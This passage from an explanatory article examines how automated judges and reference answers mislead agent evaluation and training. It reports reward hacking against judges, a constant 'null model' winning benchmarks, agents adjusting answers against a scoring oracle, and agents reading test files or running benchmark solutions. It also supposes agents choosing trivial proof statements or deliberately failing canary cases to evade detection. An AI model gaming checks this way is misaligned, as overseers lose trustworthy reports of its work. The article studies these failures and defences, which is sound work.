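| Third | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The calculation treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so the best judge now appears to be the worst. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote. It did slightly better than the vote on one of the other tests.

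Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. Test errors can be correlated, for example when two blood tests respond to the same substance or when a severe infection is easier for every test to detect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Wrongly assuming that the errors were independent biased the accuracy estimates and produced uncertainty ranges that too often missed the true values. Treating one imperfect test as the truth also caused substantial bias. The paper recommends using a model that allows for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because this reduces precision only slightly.

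Such a model still needs information about which tests are related. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally determine this from how the tests work. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, evaluated models for cases where researchers don't know which tests are related. In the simulations by Keddie and colleagues, four tests were related, but the fifth worked differently and erred independently. A panel of language models may lack a similarly independent check unless the evaluator adds one, for example by running an agent's code.

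*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without outside information or assumptions about how the judges' errors are related, the share of good answers can't be narrowed down from the votes. Any pattern of votes could have come from judges that respond the same way to good and bad answers, in which case the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that good answers get at least as many passing votes as bad ones doesn't help, because the two could still get the same number.

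A little outside information is enough to give a range for the share of an agent's answers that are good. Suppose a judge passes 70% of the answers, and earlier checks established that it passes at least 90% of good answers and fails at least 80% of bad ones. The share of good answers can't be above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, because the judge would then have passed more than 70%. It can't be below 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 63%, because the judge would then have failed more than 30%. These limits hold only if the earlier checks apply to the new agent. With several judges, this method works however their errors are related, but the evaluator should record which judges passed each answer as well as how many did. In a test on toxic comments, this made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

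### When debiasing removes real quality

Some corrections target a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. The evaluator fits a statistical model in which a judge's preference depends on each answer's quality plus a bonus for length, then subtracts the bonus. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons between answers can't separate quality from the length bonus. If a judge consistently favours longer answers, those answers may be better or the judge may be biased towards length, and both explanations predict the same choices. Making 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was right.

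The usual correction settles the matter by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Its success therefore depends on the task:

- **LLMBar**, a test set that includes attractive but inferior answers. On one such group, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues used the human verdicts to fit this correction, so it shows what is possible when true labels are available.
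- **SummEval**, the collection of rated summaries. People tended to prefer the longer summaries, and the correction reduced the share of the best ones that the method identified from 52% to 43%.
- **Nectar**, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each question. The corresponding share fell from 58% to 52%.

The need for a correction also varies by judge. In a test where length was unrelated to quality, the correction helped five cheaper judges considerably, but most of the leading models identified all the best answers without it.

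Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to apply the correction only if it agrees with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never approved a harmful correction in their tests, but with ten labels it approved only 34% of the helpful ones. The second is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. The two versions have the same quality by design, so a consistent preference for the longer one directly measures the judge's bias toward length.

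A simpler approach is to tell the judge to ignore the distracting feature. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with citations. On one set of questions, when two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added citations 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions removed this preference, and the judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

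They did much worse when both answers were correct but one was better supported. Zhao and colleagues built 100 such pairs, and both human annotators preferred the better-supported answer in 91 of them. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 chose that answer every time. Under the strictest instructions, it chose that answer only 2% of the time and called almost all the other pairs ties. Those instructions required ties as a deliberate stress test, so GPT-5.5 was largely following them. Under a milder instruction to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the better-supported answer only 71.5% of the time.

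Splitting the judging into two steps avoided most of this loss. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its claims and supporting evidence, without the citations, and then compared the records. Each of the five judges tested this way chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. The method costs more than five times as much as a single verdict, and the first step can introduce mistakes. That step also notes any missing support, so it may already do part of the judging.

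## What happens when agents are optimised against an automated reference?

In the earlier examples, a faulty reference gave agents the wrong scores but didn't change the agents. Developers also use automated references to train agents. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now use language models' verdicts as training rewards and to filter machine-written training data. An agent trained this way may copy the reference's mistakes, or find outputs that the reference rewards even though they don't do the task. Developers may also use the faulty verdicts as the standard for the next system.

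### Copying the mistakes

Suppose a shop has 1,000 refund requests. Its reference handles 900 correctly but rejects the other 100, which are for gifts and all qualify for refunds. One agent learns from the reference's verdicts and matches them 98% of the time, on gifts and on everything else. Another learns from correct decisions and is right 95% of the time on both groups.

| | Learned from the reference | Learned from correct decisions |
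|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| True score | 88.4% | 95.0% |

With more examples from the reference, the first agent could reach 100% agreement, but its true score would stop at 90%. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the same point about statistical models in general. A student trained to match a biased teacher can keep the teacher's errors no matter how much data it has.

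The reference puts the first agent 12 points ahead when it is really 6.6 points behind, an error of 18.6 points. *K2P* (2026), which uses a teacher's answers to choose between prompts, shows that such an error can't exceed twice the share of cases in which the teacher is wrong and the two candidates disagree. Here that share is about 9.3%, so the error is about as large as it could be.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured this kind of copying in particle physics. It trained small "student" networks to reproduce larger "teacher" networks' predictions about jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher. But the student also made far fewer mistakes on the background jets that the teacher correctly rejected,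 so imitation can still improve a network overall.

Random mistakes are harder for an agent to copy. If the reference had rejected a random tenth of all requests, a good agent might have learned the correct rule and become more accurate than the reference. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where stronger language models learned from weaker ones, larger models agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller models did. But the rule against gifts is simple, so a capable agent would probably learn it.

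An agent can also pick up a judge's mistakes through rewards, without seeing the judge's answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. A Llama model trained with a lenient Qwen judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for one trained with the answer key, because it never learned to decline a question.

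Scoring the student with a different judge would expose some of these errors, but not the ones that both judges share. As a further precaution, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) scored small models' summaries against the original articles rather than the teacher's answers, using judges from neither the teacher's nor the student's family.

### High scores without doing the task

The program that beat KataGo won by reaching positions that KataGo misjudged, and language-model judges have blind spots too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, on three popular benchmarks with a GPT-4 model as the judge.

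| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues tuned a text to exploit the automated judge. The text answered none of the questions, so a person would not have given it a single win. Simple self-praise won less than 1% of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

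Judges have improved since then, but unevenly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted some nearly empty answers as correct, while judges trained to resist such answers almost never did. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B rejected over 90% of constant answers when given a rubric and a model answer to each science question. Its task was easier than GPT-4's because it could compare each answer with a correct one. These results don't show how today's leading models would respond to the original attack.

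A judge's weakness affects training only if the agent happens to produce an output that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict which trick an agent will learn first from

rewarded tricks per training step = N × p × f.

A trick is rewarded N × p × f times per step on average, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the agent uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times. A trick that the agent uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times, so the agent will probably learn the first trick sooner.

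Lyu and colleagues trained a small model to solve maths problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward. In the 12 main runs where the model learned a trick, the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest value on this formula. In only 6 of those runs was it also the trick that the judge accepted most often.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would withstand an agent trained against it. On the hard problems, the agent exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Difficulty also mattered, as no agent learned a trick on the easy problems. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so a trick that the judge accepts stands out more when few honest attempts succeed.

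The researchers had planted the tricks in the agent's earlier training. Without this, the agent almost never produced them and exploited nothing in 300 steps. Larger agents in longer training may find tricks on their own, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

Training an agent with a faulty judge can also make the agent less capable. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight experiments, the total kept rising while the normal score fell or stalled. One small model initially scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Training with the ordinary judge raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was as large as the score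 that counted as completing the task, so milder biases may do less harm.

A different benchmark may not reveal the damage. After a model learned self-praise on another dataset, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

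### Agents that can look up the score

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents a scoring oracle, a tool that compared their current answers with the correct ones and returned a score. In most tasks, the agent had to find and run a specialist scientific model, such as one that estimates galaxies' redshifts from images.

An agent could use the tool to check its method, or keep adjusting its answers until the score rose. The researchers flagged a run as a likely case of the second if the agent called the tool at least five times and had only edited files, without running code, before at least half of the repeat calls. They flagged 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%).

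In the table, 0 means the agent did no better than its language model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist model.

| Agent's model | No oracle | Oracle, all runs | Oracle, without flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

Leaving out the flagged runs barely changes the scores, so searching explains little of these agents' overall performance. For Step-3.7-Flash, however, leaving them out cuts the oracle's benefit by nearly half, from 0.024 to 0.013. The definition would also miss an agent that reran its code before every call and kept whichever version scored best.

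Runs that likely involved searching were most common in the galaxy task, at 10% to 15% of runs, and one agent called the tool 111 times. The task has only 20 galaxies, so adjustments that raise the score on them may not work on other galaxies.

The 4.4% may not apply to agents trained to score well on such a tool. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a tool-use benchmark 0.6% of the time, and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The paper calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models.

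Agents may also find answers they were not meant to see. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the programs that agents ran, the files they opened and the network connections they made. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 2 of them, the agent had run the benchmark's own solution instead of doing the task, and in 6 it had read the test files. All of these cases involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which accounted for 27 of the 88 combinations.

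All these runs got full marks on the tests. When an agent has read a test file, passing no longer shows that it could have done the task without the file, although it may not have copied from it.

### Models that certify models

A reference's errors can also pass into the next reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from several months of running self-improving agents. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, another judges the results, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version. Most of the work was reviewing contracts, but one task was rating code quality from 1 to 5.

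For that task, senior engineers scored 15 software directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label another 39 directories. Wahi acknowledges that this uses a language model as ground truth, which the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

Suppose the labelling model is too lenient on code that hides its own errors. A stricter, more accurate judge would then score worse on those 39 directories. Developers who tuned the judge to match the labels would make it too lenient as well, and any agent that learned from its verdicts would pick up the same bias. Each system could agree closely with the one before it without anyone noticing the original mistake.

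The 0.3 points may also understate the labelling model's error, because Wahi measured it on the directories used for tuning. A judge that Wahi tuned on 15 directories matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but differences between human and model labels could also explain part of it.

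Several of the self-improving systems learned the wrong lesson:

- One optimiser deleted the judge's scoring guide. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the software entered a 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the human scores, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the empty guide.
- Another optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.
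- A data error had marked a contract without its required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Because the agent was optimised against the reference, the data error made it worse at reviewing any contract with the same problem. In an ordinary evaluation, the error would only have lowered its score by one mark.

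Rewriting the code judge's scoring guide over four rounds did not help. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, and Wahi presents this as the only change that worked. But the judge's score matched exactly on just five more directories, 28 instead of 23, and it had started at 25, so chance could explain much of the gain.

Wahi states other limits. All the agents and judges came from one model family, the pass rates come from single runs, and most of the ten test suites had fewer than 20 cases. The systems are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Wahi recorded failures as they came up, without a systematic search, so the paper can't show how common they are.

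### Why a proof checker is different

A proof checker can stay reliable under far more optimisation than a language-model judge can. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however confidently it is written. In the terms used for test oracles, Lean is sound, but it is not complete because it also rejects correct arguments that aren't written out in full detail.

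Mathematicians applied this standard to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by hand (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Using separate programs also guards against a bug in any one checker.

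People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly ½. If someone mistakenly restricted the formal statement to numbers with a real part above 1, it would be true and easy to prove, because the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

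Checking the statement means reading it, the definitions it relies on and any extra axioms. This is far less work than reading the proof, and for a famous problem many mathematicians can do it. An obscure theorem or a software specification may get much less attention. If an agent earns a reward for any accepted proof and also writes the statement, it can choose a trivial one, so someone else should set the statement first.

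### Rules, hidden cases and fresh labels

Few tasks have a standard as complete as Lean's, but **deterministic checks** can still prevent particular failures. In Wahi's system, a change that breaks a fixed rule can't go ahead, even if a language-model reviewer approves it. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Measuring the result mattered at least as much as the rules, because six of these changes had passed both the rules and the reviewer. The system reversed them only after a new test showed that the pass rate had fallen, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

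Fixed rules can also be wrong, as in the software that entered a 3 for every missing score, and they cover only the cases their writers thought of. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one known trick, and each time the agent learned a different trick.

Hidden cases can show whether an optimiser has improved an agent or only fitted it to the visible tests. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this evidence of real improvement, but the hidden gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

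Hiding the questions doesn't help if the judge is flawed. Zheng and colleagues tuned their constant text on other, public questions, and it still won on the benchmarks.

A test case that no agent would pass without seeing the expected answer can reveal that answers have leaked. One of Wahi's contract suites accidentally included a case that required the agent to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. Agents that could read stored results from earlier runs passed it and scored 100% on the suite, compared with 68.1% without access to those files. An agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing such a case, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

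**Fresh human labels** on the outputs that the agent produces after optimisation provide a check on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows why older labels aren't enough. It used 6,642 human-verified labels to test judges that decide whether an attack has made a model produce harmful content. The judges often did little better than chance, although earlier studies had reported high agreement with people. The attacks had changed what the outputs looked like, and many attacks appeared more successful than they were because the judges made mistakes.

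A modest number of human labels can expose a large error in a judge. If the judge passes 80% of an agent's outputs and people pass 60% of a random sample of 100, the 95% range for the human figure is about 50% to 70%, well below the judge's. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take roughly 300 labels. A person would have needed to read only a few of the null model's answers to notice the judge's error.
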